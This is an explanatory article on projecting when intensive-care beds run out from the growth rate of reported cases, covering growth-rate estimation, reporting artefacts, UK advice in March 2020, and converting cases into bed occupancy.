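# Projecting when intensive-care beds run out from the growth rate of cases

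## What an intensive-care capacity projection is

An intensive-care capacity projection is a calculation of the date when an epidemic's patients will need more intensive-care beds than a region can provide. Planners usually start with the daily growth of reported cases, which are new infections confirmed by a test and published by the health authorities. They carry that growth forward, work out how many of the cases will end up in intensive care, and compare the result with the number of beds. They did this many times in March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading fast in Europe and nobody knew how long the growth would last. Hospitals in Lombardy and Madrid had too few beds to treat every patient who needed intensive care, as Ritter, Ott and colleagues report in *COVID-19* (2021), a statistical study of those two regions and Berlin.

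### Intensive care and its beds

An intensive-care unit (ICU) treats patients with organ failure that doctors may still be able to reverse. A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs, a dialysis machine cleans the blood in place of the kidneys, and drugs support the circulation while staff monitor the patient around the clock. The French staffing recommendations *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* reserve these techniques for a dedicated unit with its own architecture, equipment and personnel, so adding a ventilator to an ordinary hospital bed does not make it an intensive-care bed.

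Intensive-care (ICU) beds are a small fraction of all hospital beds. The OECD's *Hospital beds and occupancy* (2025), which compares mostly rich countries, gives an average of 17 ICU beds per 100,000 people in 2023, against about 420 hospital beds of all kinds. New Zealand and Sweden had fewer than 5 ICU beds per 100,000, while Czechia and Estonia had around 40 or more. Poorer countries have far fewer ICU beds. *A national survey of Intensive Care Medicine Services in Portugal* includes figures of 0.1 per 100,000 for Uganda and 0.8 for Bangladesh.

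They are also slow to add, mostly because of the staff they need. *Recommendations on the structure, personal, and organization of intensive care units* (Waydhas, Riessen and colleagues, 2023), written for the German intensive-care society, calls for at least 0.7 full-time doctors per bed, a doctor with intensive-care training on the unit at every hour, and specialist training for more than 30% of the nurses on each shift. The doctor who leads the unit needs two years of training beyond a full specialist qualification. The unit needs even more nurses than doctors. By the Japanese definitions in *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*, an ICU has one nurse for every two patients and a general ward has one for every seven or ten. Ten extra ICU beds therefore need five nurses at any hour, enough to staff a general ward of 35 to 50 patients.

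Hospitals can add intensive-care beds in an emergency. Ritter and colleagues note that Madrid tripled its 540 ICU beds during the pandemic and that some hospitals in Lombardy multiplied theirs by four or five. Hospitals had to move staff from other work to run those beds, because training an intensive-care specialist takes far longer than a month. The OECD judges that staffing was a more pressing constraint in the pandemic than the number of beds.

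### New cases and occupied beds

Case reports count events, such as the number of people who tested positive on Tuesday. An intensive-care unit has to cope with its occupancy, which is the number of patients in its beds at one moment. The two numbers can differ greatly because patients remain in their beds after the day they are admitted.

The number of occupied beds can be much larger than the number of daily admissions. Ritter and colleagues best matched Berlin's data from March 2020 by assuming that 6% of reported cases entered intensive care six days after the report and stayed for 12 days. If Berlin had reported a steady 1,000 cases a day, 60 patients would have entered intensive care daily. With each staying 12 days, they would have filled 720 beds at once. Berlin had 1,045 ICU beds at the time for all patients, so comparing that total with only the 60 daily admissions would have made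 capacity seem ample.

The delays also mean that occupancy keeps rising after cases level off. If daily cases in Berlin had suddenly stopped rising, admissions would have kept rising for six days. Occupancy would have risen for another eleven days after that, until the last of the smaller, earlier groups of patients had left their beds.

### Exponential growth and its units

A count grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion every day. An infection spreads this way as long as each infected person infects, on average, the same number of others over the same span of time. Growth stops being exponential when people change their behaviour or enough of them become immune. Exponential growth differs only slightly from linear growth at first, but the difference later becomes very large. A daily count that starts at 100 reaches 310 after two weeks if it rises by 15 a day, but passes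 700 if it rises by 15% a day.

Epidemiologists state the speed of growth in three ways. The growth rate, r, is a continuous daily rate, so a count that starts at N is N × e^(rt) after t days, where e is about 2.718. The percentage growth per day, written as a decimal, is e^r − 1, so r = ln(1 + daily growth). The doubling time, the number of days the count takes to double, is ln(2)/r, or about 0.693/r.

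| Growth rate (r) | Growth per day | Doubling time | Multiplication over 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 7.3% | 9.9 days | 2.7 times |
| 0.14 | 15.0% | 5.0 days | 7.1 times |
| 0.225 | 25.2% | 3.1 days | 23 times |

Doubling the growth rate squares the multiplication factor, as the first two rows show (2.7 times 2.7 is roughly 7.1).

When cases have grown at a steady rate for some weeks, occupancy grows at that rate too. If epidemic patients fill a quarter of the beds available to them, a region is two doublings from the limit. That is about 20 days at r = 0.07, ten days at r = 0.14 and six at r = 0.225. Hospitals normally add beds much more slowly. The OECD average was 14.1 ICU beds per 100,000 people in 2019 and 17 in 2023, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of countries. That is a rise of about a fifth over four years that included a pandemic, while a count growing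 at r = 0.14 rises by a fifth in less than a day and a half.

### Why planners calculate instead of guessing

People are bad at extending exponential growth by eye. The classic evidence is an experiment published in 1975 by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They showed people an exponentially growing pollution index, either as numbers or as a graph, and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later value. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) gives a similar series for the years 1971 to 1975: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the series reaches 22,026 in 1980.

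Most people's answers in the 1975 experiment fell far short of the correct value. The researchers modeled each answer with a formula in which a person applies only a fraction, β, of the true exponent and scales the result by a personal multiplier, which varied considerably between people. For most people, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. With a starting value of 148 and a multiplier of 1, these fractions give estimates for 1980 of about 400 from numbers and about 180 from a graph. The poorer result with graphs is a concern because the public mostly sees epidemics as curves on a chart.

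Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, repeated the exercise with an epidemic on 25 and 26 March 2020. They told 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities and none from science or engineering courses, that a country had 974 infections, and asked how many it would have in 30 days. One group read that infections grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days. The two growth rates are the same, and the right answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, which is a good reason to quote a doubling time next to any growth rate. Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. In the first group, 83% thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but 90% had guessed too low themselves. Most participants in both groups also badly underestimated how many infections a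 country would avoid by slowing the growth to 9% a day.

People make this error even about the recent past. In a study from the same month, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the total number of coronavirus cases on each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average estimates formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

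All of this supports doing the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that an epidemic will keep growing at its present rate. A planner can't simply stipulate a growth rate, as Schonger and Sele did with 26% a day for a month.

### The calculation in outline

To make a projection, planners first estimate the growth rate from recent reported cases. They then convert cases into occupancy using the ICU fraction (the share of reported cases who later enter intensive care), the lag from report to ICU admission, and the length of stay (the number of days a patient occupies a bed). Next they determine available capacity, the number of staffed intensive-care beds left for the epidemic's patients after other patients' needs are met. Finally, they project occupancy forward at the estimated growth rate to find the crossing date, the day occupancy reaches available capacity.

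### Where the practice comes from

Hospital planners were estimating bed demand in pandemics well before anyone published projections of when beds would run out. *Pandemic Influenza and Hospital Resources*, a Dutch simulation from 2007, assumed that up to half the population of the northern Netherlands would catch a new influenza. Patients would occupy at most 1,227 ordinary beds at once, and the region's hospitals could free 3,940, so the researchers focused on the peak occupancy of intensive-care beds.

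Researchers ran several such simulations during the influenza pandemic of 2009. *Epidemiologic Modeling with FluSurge for Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Outbreak, Queensland, Australia* reports that between 20 and 29 May modellers used FluSurge, a program from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to estimate the load on hospitals in four Queensland districts. They had no data on the new virus, so they assumed, based on earlier American pandemics, that a quarter of the population would fall ill over 12 weeks. In August Zilberberg, Sandrock and Shorr (2009), in *Swine origin influenza A (H1N1) virus and ICU capacity in the US*, calculated that 331,587 Americans would need mechanical ventilation for respiratory failure, and that the country might have to provide about a third more ventilation than in a normal year. Balcan, Colizza and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the critical care demand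 and antibiotics resources needed*, followed in December with a model of the autumn wave.

The burden on French hospitals was then milder on average, but very uneven. *Interest of a simple on-line screening registry for measuring ICU burden* covers 69 ICUs that reported daily to an online registry. Influenza patients took up only 7.6% of the beds overall, but in 32 of the units their share passed 15%, the level the researchers had set beforehand as critical. Figures for large geographical areas were a poor guide to where the peaks would come, so a region can appear to have enough beds while individual hospitals fill up.

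The Queensland planners had to assume the size and length of the outbreak. By March 2020 modellers could use case counts, which governments were publishing every day and which were climbing steeply. For most models of ICU load from that period, according to Ritter and colleagues, modellers fitted an exponential curve to cumulative cases or to the number of ICU patients, then extended it, usually for 14 days, assuming that the growth would hold. Beds were projected to run out on the date when the curve reached the number available, and researchers in Italy and elsewhere published such dates within days.

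### Who uses the date, and for what

University researchers, hospital planners and government advisers make these projections to help decide whether to open more beds and whether to restrict contact between people. In 2020, Berlin planned to expand from 1,045 ICU beds in March to 2,267 by the end of April, and it closed schools on 23 March. The date when beds run out matters to both decisions because both measures take time to work. New beds need staff, and a restriction imposed today has almost no effect on the next week's admissions, because those patients are already infected. Extra beds alone cause only a short delay when growth is fast. If occupancy were growing at r = 0.14, Berlin's entire expansion would delay the crossing date by five or six days.

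A conditional projection is a statement of what follows if a named condition, such as constant growth, holds. Modellers can make one without expecting the condition to hold, whereas a forecast is a statement of what they expect to happen.

The British government's pandemic modelling group, SPI-M-O, published conditional projections. Its *Medium-term projections explainer, 31 October 2020* (2020) states that they "are not forecasts or predictions" and take no account of future changes in policy or behaviour. A year later, SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2021) explicitly assumed that the epidemic would continue to follow the trends in the data up to 18 October. It added that the projections could not fully reflect changes in the previous two to three weeks, because infected people take time to develop symptoms and more time to need a hospital.

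## Estimating the current growth rate from case counts

Suppose a region's weekly average of reported cases rises from 150 to 400 a day in seven days. Steady growth at rate r multiplies the count by e^(7r) in that time, so r = ln(400/150)/7 ≈ 0.14 per day. Reported cases are growing by about 15% a day and doubling about every five days.

Planners use weekly averages because laboratories and health authorities report fewer cases at weekends. Comparing a Sunday with a Wednesday would mostly measure that reporting pattern, whereas a weekly average includes each day of the week once. However, the two averages draw on 14 days of counts, so they give a growth rate for the past fortnight, and a slowdown that began three days ago would hardly show in it.

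Chance also affects the counts, and planners can't measure how much from two averages, so they fit a curve to the daily counts.

### Three ways to fit a growth rate

The simplest method is to take the natural logarithm of each day's count and fit a straight line to the results. If cases grow exponentially, ln(cases) rises by r each day, so the slope of the line is the growth rate. Plotting the points also helps, because a bend in them means that growth isn't steady and no single value of r describes it.

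A straight-line fit gives every point the same weight, even though small counts are proportionally less reliable. If cases occur independently, a count that averages 4 typically varies by about 2 either way, or 50%, while a count that averages 400 varies by about 20, or 5%. A few small early counts can therefore tilt the line. Days without any cases are also a problem, because zero has no logarithm. *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves*, a study of Spain, replaced each zero with 0.1. This choice is arbitrary and has a large effect, since on a logarithmic scale 0.1 is as far below 1 as 10 is above it. Least squares, the usual fitting procedure, gives no uncertainty range unless the planner assumes something about the errors. The standard assumption is that they are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, which Ma (2020),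 in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, considers doubtful for case counts.

Regression models designed for counts can handle zeros and give small counts less weight. The planner assumes that the expected number of cases on day t is exp(a + r·t + w), where a sets the starting level, r is the growth rate and w is an adjustment for the day of the week. A computer finds the values that make the observed counts most probable. Poisson regression assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, so a count that averages 400 has a standard deviation of 20. Real counts usually scatter more than that, because infections come in clusters and laboratories report in batches. Negative-binomial regression allows for the extra scatter. In the form that *EpiLPS* uses, the variance is μ + μ²/ρ, where μ is the mean and a smaller ρ means more scatter. With ρ = 20,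 a count that averages 400 has a standard deviation of about 92.

The extra scatter widens the uncertainty range considerably. In the invented region, Poisson scatter alone would give a 95% confidence interval for r of 0.13 to 0.15. If the variance were ten times as large, the interval would be 0.11 to 0.17, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.0 to 6.4 days.

Even the wider range may be too narrow, because chance affects the epidemic as well as the counting. If one infected person happens to infect 20 others at a wedding, those 20 go on to infect more, and the count stays high for weeks. Ma calls this process error, as distinct from observation error, which arises when cases go unrecorded. Most fits ignore process error because it is hard to include. To test the effect of ignoring it, Ma simulated 400 epidemics with the same underlying growth rate and calculated a confidence interval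 from each, using two growth curves that level off over time. About 95% of the intervals should have contained the true growth rate, but only 43% did with the simpler curve and 65% with the more flexible one.

The straight line and the basic regression both assume that r is constant throughout the period. A generalised additive model (GAM) lets r vary by replacing r·t with a smooth curve, s(t), whose slope on any day is that day's growth rate. *Time-varying reproduction number estimation* reports that British modellers used GAMs to produce rapid estimates for government decisions. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) also lets the growth rate vary, calculating it as the difference between the logarithms of modelled case counts on successive days. It cautions that case counts probably lag behind infections and vary more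 smoothly, so a sudden change in transmission appears late and more gradual than it was.

A GAM still needs an assumption about how smooth the curve is. Its estimates are also least reliable at the end of the data, where a planner needs the growth rate, because there are counts on only one side. The preprint *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) mentions these edge effects and advises against extending the curve beyond the data. A planner can instead hold the latest slope constant and state this as a condition of the projection. The uncertainty range then covers doubt about the recent slope, but not the chance that growth will change next week.

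### How many days to include

A short fitting window gives a noisy estimate, and a long one can miss a slowdown. Suppose that growth in the invented region drops from 0.14 to 0.07, and that a week later a planner fits a straight line to the logarithms of the daily counts. If the counts scatter by about 20% around the trend after correction for the day of the week, the planner would typically get these results:

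| Days fitted | Estimate of r | 95% range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.14 | 9.9 days |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 6.8 days |
| 21 | 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 5.8 days |

The seven-day fit gives the correct growth rate on average, but its range runs from no growth to growth that has not slowed. The 21-day fit appears the most precise, but its estimate is the furthest from the true rate.

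Estimates from real data also depend on which days are included. *The R0 package*, a paper describing a software toolbox, uses the growth rate of the 1918 influenza epidemic in Germany to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The first 32 days of data gave an estimate of 1.34, with a 95% range of 1.33 to 1.36, while days 7 to 22 gave 1.56.

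Ma concludes that no reliable method exists for choosing the window, though researchers have proposed several rules. *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection* attributes one rule of thumb to White and Pagano, which is to assume exponential growth only until total infections reach the square root of the population. For four million people, that is 2,000 infections. Even if 6% of them needed intensive care, that would be 120 patients, so in a large city the period the rule allows ends well before the beds are full. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* uses a window from the last low point before the epidemic's peak to the day after the peak, but nobody can identify the peak while cases are still rising.

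Another option is to fit a curve that accounts for the slowdown. Ma tested two such curves on a simulated epidemic, and both gave stable estimates of the initial growth rate with any window ending at or before the peak. However, a planner projecting bed demand needs the present rate, which may be much lower.

Fixed windows are easier to use in real time. *Estimating the trend of COVID-19 in Norway by combining multiple surveillance indicators* fits a negative-binomial regression with a weekend term to 25 days at a time and assigns the result to the middle day. The latest estimate from a full window is therefore 12 days old, and at r = 0.14 cases multiply more than fivefold in 12 days. Much shorter windows can't separate the trend from the weekly reporting pattern, since a single week contains only one Sunday. Two weeks is a reasonable minimum for a model with day-of-week terms. It also helps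 to compare estimates from windows of different lengths. If the estimate falls steadily as the window gets shorter, growth is probably slowing.

### Why cumulative totals mislead

The modellers who fitted their early COVID-19 projections to running totals were following common practice. *A quantitative compendium of COVID-19 epidemiology* (2020) describes an exponential fit to cumulative infections as the usual way to estimate the growth rate. Totals are attractive because they form a smooth curve, but that smoothness arises only because each total includes all the earlier ones.

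Suppose that the region's daily count climbs at r = 0.14 until it reaches 400 and then stops rising. The total of an exponentially growing count is roughly the daily count divided by r, so by then the region has had about 400/0.14 = 2,860 cases. The next day's 400 cases raise the total by 14%, the same rate as before. After a week at 400 cases a day, the total is 5,660 and still growing by about 7% a day. A planner who fitted that week's totals would report a growth rate of 0.10 and a doubling time of seven days, although daily cases had not risen. The total would keep rising even if daily cases fell.

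Fitting a model to cumulative counts also makes the estimate look far more certain than it is. Standard methods assume that each observation has its own independent error, but an error in Monday's count carries into every later total. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated outbreaks with a known reproduction number, generating 500 sets of data at each of three levels of measurement noise. They then fitted the same model to the weekly counts and to the running totals. Both gave estimates that were about right on average, because totals grow at the same rate as new cases while growth is steady. But with running totals, confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so only about 25% of the time.

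King and colleagues give three reasons for the false precision. The fit treats successive errors as independent when they are linked, and it underestimates the noise in the data because accumulation smooths it away. Their model also did not include chance in the epidemic itself, so the uncertainty of its forecasts grew too slowly with time. They advise modellers never to fit cumulative counts. Switching to weekly counts would not fix the third fault, so they also recommend models that include chance in transmission.

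The practice was common in the West African Ebola epidemic that prompted their work. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, compares 16 estimates of the reproduction number for individual countries. The typical uncertainty range was about 85% narrower for the 11 that used cumulative counts than for the five that used weekly or similar data. The groups also differed in their models, so the data may not explain the whole gap, but the narrower ranges are consistent with King and colleagues' simulations.

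When authorities publish only cumulative totals, a planner can subtract each total from the next to get the number of new cases. If updates come at irregular intervals, as they did in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the planner divides the increase by the number of days between updates. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, a study of that outbreak, used this method.

### When reported cases grow faster than infections

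The number of reported cases depends on the number of infections and on the share of them that testing finds. If that share is constant, a region that finds one infection in ten will measure the same growth rate as a region that finds them all. If the share changes, its growth rate adds to that of infections. For example, if the share found in the invented region were 1.5 times as large in the second week as in the first, that would account for ln(1.5)/7 = 0.06 of the measured 0.14. Infections would then be growing at 0.08 per day and doubling every 8.4 days instead of every five.

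More testing is the most obvious reason reported cases can grow faster than infections. Britain could process about 5,000 tests a day on 23 March 2020 and aimed for 110,000 by mid-April, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), the record of a meeting of the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). If reported cases had risen in step with that planned capacity, they would have grown at about 0.13 a day even with no increase in infections. In practice the effect is smaller, because the people tested first are usually those most likely to be infected.

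The check is test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive. If the region ran 3,000 tests a day in the first week and 8,000 in the second, 5% were positive both times, and wider testing could explain the whole rise. If it ran 3,000 a day throughout, positivity rose from 5% to 13%, and more testing can't be the explanation. The Norwegian researchers included the number of tests in their regression, so it estimated growth in the positive share. But positivity is also biased, because extra tests often go to people with milder symptoms or none, which lowers the positive share even if infections are steady. When testing expands, growth in cases is therefore likely to overstate growth in infections, while growth in positivity is likely to understate it.

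Hospital admissions provide a second check, since seriously ill people need a hospital whatever the testing policy. If the growth in cases is real, admissions should grow at a similar rate some days later. But hospital data can also mislead. On 20 March 2020, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) warned that patients might be catching the virus in hospital, which could make intensive-care numbers temporarily grow faster than infections outside. *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) records that two days earlier, England's hospital surveillance data had improved but not yet stabilised, which made trends harder to analyse.

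Reporting delays can exaggerate growth or hide it. When a laboratory clears a backlog, old infections appear as today's cases. If 100 of the region's 400 daily cases came from a backlog, the true average would be 300, and r would be 0.10 instead of 0.14. Counting cases by test date removes the false surge but creates a false slowdown, because some results for the latest days haven't arrived yet. A planner can estimate how many are missing by comparing the counts first published for last week with the current counts for the same days, and can then leave out the days that are still incomplete.

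A change in the case definition usually causes a sudden jump in the case count. If authorities begin to count patients diagnosed without a laboratory test, the daily number may double overnight and then grow at the old rate. A line fitted across the change would then be too steep. Applying one definition to the whole series avoids this problem. If that isn't possible, the periods before and after the change can be fitted separately, and the two slopes should agree if only the definition has changed.

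Imported cases, meaning people infected elsewhere, can make the count climb even where the disease barely spreads locally. They were a large part of Australia's early count in 2020. In an extreme example from the Chinese province of Shaanxi, *Importation, Local Transmission, and Model Selection in Estimating the Transmissibility of COVID-19* reports a growth rate of 0.020 a day from locally infected cases alone, while an earlier study that mixed imported and local cases had estimated 0.23. Even the lower figure was probably too high, since the fitted curve kept rising after the real outbreak had ended. Where contact tracers have recorded the source of infection, planners can check for this effect by fitting local cases alone. In Britain this would have made no difference by 23 March, when SAGE put arrivals at about 0.5% of cases.

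Reported cases can also grow more slowly than infections. From 13 March 2020, Britain told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2021), the published version of the 2020 preprint, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues argue that unless community testing expands, growth is more likely to be underestimated than overestimated. Reporting can easily fall behind a fast epidemic, while an artefact that exaggerates growth is unlikely to last more than a few days or to appear in many countries at once.

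### How fast COVID-19 was growing in March 2020

Early estimates of the doubling time differed widely. The compendium lists 7.4, 6.4, 4.2 and 2.9 days from different research groups, mostly for the outbreak in Wuhan, and one range of 2.3 to 3.3 days. The 7.4-day estimate came from cases up to 4 January 2020 and had a 95% range of 4.2 to 14 days. Despite that uncertainty, estimates and assumptions of five to seven days dominated the literature. Pellis and colleagues attribute this partly to the reputation of the modelling groups and journals that published them.

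Their own study covered every European country with more than 1,000 confirmed cases by 27 March. For each country, they fitted a regression to nine days of daily counts, starting when its total reached 20. They fixed this window in advance because the results were highly sensitive to it, although they adjusted it slightly for Denmark and Romania. Doubling times before restrictions took effect ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days and averaged just under three. A generalised additive model with day-of-week terms gave similar results for the five largest epidemics.

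Increased testing could have inflated these figures, so the researchers also looked at hospital and intensive-care admissions in Italy. These doubled every two to three days, at least as fast as confirmed cases. The researchers had to infer admissions from changes in occupancy, assuming that few patients had left yet, which is plausible so early in an epidemic. The rise in admissions and the agreement between countries with different testing policies are together strong evidence that the growth was real.

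British advisers were still using the slower figures in mid-March. The minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus*, on 16 March, put the doubling time at five to six days, and on 18 March SAGE judged five to seven days a reasonable assumption. That day the Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, advised the prime minister that London's normal intensive-care capacity would be full in 15 days, according to government papers released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). London had 800 such beds, with a little over 100 occupied, leaving room for about three doublings. Those would take 15 days with a five-day doubling time, but only nine with a three-day doubling time.

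The estimate changed within days. On 20 March Pellis and colleagues presented their three-day doubling time to the government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, and analysts from Public Health England had independently reached the same figure. The group's consensus statement that day put the doubling time for intensive-care cases at three to five days. Ministers were still told on 21 March that the doubling time was slightly under five days, and that London would run out of beds in 15 days, or nine in the worst case. The minutes record an objection that the doubling figures were wrong. On 23 March SAGE adopted a doubling time of three to four days for intensive-care patients. The public learned of the change on 27 March, when the minister Michael Gove announced that cases were doubling every three to four days. Peston (2020) reported in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus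 outbreak?* that the government's forecasts had initially assumed a doubling time of five days.

People who were involved disagree about when the new figure began to influence policy. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that SAGE had changed its advice in mid-March because the doubling time had turned out to be three days instead of six or seven. The scientist James Annan disputed this in a letter to the Inquiry, published on the blog julesandjames (2023), pointing out that SAGE still assumed five days or more in its minutes of 16 and 18 March. The minutes support Annan on the dates. They also show that on 18 March SAGE recommended closing schools nationally while still using the slower figure, so a three-day doubling time can't have been the official basis for that advice.

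Pellis and colleagues, who took part in the discussions, say their results were key evidence for closing pubs and restaurants on 20 March and for the lockdown that followed. The faster growth left no time to wait and see whether the existing measures were working, which SAGE had expected to take two to three weeks. With a doubling time of three days, London's spare beds could fill in nine days, and Pellis and colleagues estimated that a new measure would take at least that long to show in the case counts.

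## Converting reported cases into occupied intensive-care beds

The invented region reports 400 cases a day, and the count is growing at r = 0.14. Suppose that 3% of reported cases enter intensive care seven days after the report, and that each patient stays for ten days. On these assumptions, the region's patients occupy about 24 beds today. Multiplying 400 cases by 3% to get 12 patients a day, and then by ten days, gives 120 beds, which would be correct if daily cases had not been growing.

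### Little's law

Multiplying admissions by length of stay is an application of Little's law, a theorem from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The average number of people in a system equals the average number who arrive per day times the average number of days each one spends there. For an intensive-care unit, that means:

occupancy = admissions per day × length of stay

The law holds even if patients arrive in bunches and stay for different lengths of time. It requires only two numbers. The Australian researchers Meares and Jones used it in a 2020 projection.

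Little's law describes long-run averages, so it needs steady admissions. If 12 patients enter every day and each stays for ten days, the beds today hold 12 patients from each of the last ten days. In a growing epidemic, fewer patients entered on the earlier days. Today's admissions also come from cases reported a week ago, when the region had 150 a day, so only 4.5 patients enter today. Little's law then gives 45 beds, which is still nearly twice the right number.

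Long-run averages can also hide a surge. *Data-Driven Modeling of IRCU Patient Flow in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Navas-Ortega, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) simulates a respiratory unit in Granada that provides care one level below intensive care. With constant admissions, the unit levelled off at about 60 patients. A temporary surge in admissions pushed it to a peak of about 138, above the paper's illustrative limit of 75 beds.

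### Adding up past cases

The general method is to go back through earlier days and count the patients who are still in bed. Occupancy on day t is the sum, over every earlier day, of the admissions on that day times the chance that a patient is still there:

N(t) = Σ A(t − u) × S(u)

Here A(t − u) is the number of patients who entered intensive care u days ago, and S(u) is the chance that a stay lasts longer than u days. The sum works for any pattern of admissions over time. Akbari-Moghaddam, Down and colleagues (2025) used it in *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning* to estimate bed needs at five neonatal intensive-care units in Calgary.

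Admissions depend on earlier cases in the same way. If a share f₁ of cases enter intensive care one day after being reported, f₂ after two days, and so on, then A(t) = f₁ × c(t − 1) + f₂ × c(t − 2) + …, where c(t) is the number of cases reported on day t. The shares add up to the ICU fraction, f.

Early in an epidemic nobody knows these distributions well, so planners often assign every patient the same lag, L, and the same length of stay, W. The sum then reduces to the ICU fraction times the cases reported over W consecutive days, ending L days ago. In the invented region, those are the cases reported from seven to 16 days ago. Daily reports rose from 43 to 150 over that period and totaled about 866. Three percent of those cases is about 26 patients.

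The sum counts everyone who needs a bed, whether or not one is free. Queueing theorists call this a system with infinitely many servers. Once a region's beds are full, actual occupancy stops rising but the calculated number keeps growing. A planner who fits the sum to occupancy data from full hospitals will therefore underestimate need.

### The formula for constant growth

When cases grow at a constant rate, a single formula can replace the sum. If the region reports c cases a day now, it reported c × e^(−rx) a day x days ago. A patient who entered intensive care u days ago appeared in the case reports L + u days ago, so admissions at that time were f × c × e^(−r(L + u)) a day. The patients in bed now are those for whom u lies between 0 and W. Adding them up as a continuous flow (integrating over u from 0 to W) gives:

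N = f · c · e^(−rL) · (1 − e^(−rW)) / r

For the region, f × c is 12 admissions a day. The lag factor, e^(−0.98), is 0.375, which reduces this to 4.5. The last factor, (1 − e^(−1.4))/0.14, is 5.4 days, which replaces the ten-day stay. Multiplying 4.5 by 5.4 gives 24 beds. The daily sum gave 26 because it counts each patient as occupying a bed for the whole day of admission.

As r approaches zero, the factor for the lag approaches 1 and the last factor approaches W, so the formula turns into Little's law. The same 400 cases a day can therefore mean very different numbers of beds:

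| Growth rate (r) | Beds occupied at 400 cases a day | Beds per 100 daily cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.14 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.07 | 53 | 13 |
| 0 | 120 | 30 |
| −0.05 (cases falling) | 221 | 55 |

Each row assumes that the growth rate has held for at least 17 days, the lag plus the length of stay.

If the region's cases stopped growing today and stayed at 400 a day, admissions would keep rising for a week, from 4.5 to 12 a day. Occupancy would rise from 24 beds today to 65 after seven days and 120 after 17. The number of occupied beds per daily case would rise fivefold, even though the disease would be no more severe and 3% of cases would still need intensive care. A hospital manager who planned using today's ratio would have a fifth of the beds needed.

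In *Flattening the Curve*, Palomo, Pender and colleagues (2020) modelled admissions during an epidemic wave as a bell-shaped curve. When every patient had the same length of stay, occupancy peaked half a stay later than admissions. Spreading the same 100 patients over twice as long halved the peak in daily admissions. With variable stays averaging ten days, however, peak occupancy fell only from 68 beds to 53, because many patients admitted on the busiest days were still occupying beds at the same time.

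### Why different values can fit equally well

Planners often estimate the ICU fraction, lag and length of stay by trying different values until the calculated occupancy matches the real one. This works poorly under constant growth, because occupancy is then a fixed multiple of daily cases. In the invented region the multiple is 0.061, and the data can't show which values produced it. These three sets all match the region's occupancy, today and on every earlier day:

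| ICU fraction | Lag | Length of stay | Beds today | Beds if cases stay at 400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.47% | 0 days | 3 days | 24 | 30 |
| 3% | 7 days | 10 days | 24 | 120 |
| 3.92% | 10 days | 15 days | 24 | 235 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more days of data don't help as long as growth remains constant. It doesn't affect a projection that assumes constant growth, since all three sets give the same crossing date. But if growth slows, a planner who used the first set would expect occupancy to level off at 30 beds within three days, while one who used the third would expect it to climb for 25 days and reach 235.

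Changes in the lag, the ICU fraction and the length of stay can offset one another because each has a predictable effect on occupancy. At r = 0.14, adding five days to the lag halves occupancy, just as halving the ICU fraction does. The length of stay has little effect while growth is fast. Doubling it from 10 to 20 days raises today's occupancy by only a quarter, because few patients entered intensive care more than 10 days ago. Once growth stops, however, the same change doubles the number of beds needed.

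Other kinds of data can separate the values. With daily admissions as well as occupancy, a planner can estimate the length of stay. Admissions alone can't separate the share of cases admitted from the delay before admission, since admitting 3% of cases after seven days produces almost the same number as admitting 1.5% after two days. To separate these, the planner needs records that link each patient's test to the date of admission. *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025), a guide to software that checks whether data can determine a model's parameters, also stresses the need for several kinds of observation in complex models.

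British modellers took this approach with EpiBeds, a model used to produce weekly bed forecasts for the National Health Service. They fitted it to daily admissions, hospital occupancy, ICU occupancy and hospital deaths (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2022, *EpiBeds*). They took the average lengths of stay from individual patient records and held them fixed, so they had fewer values to estimate.

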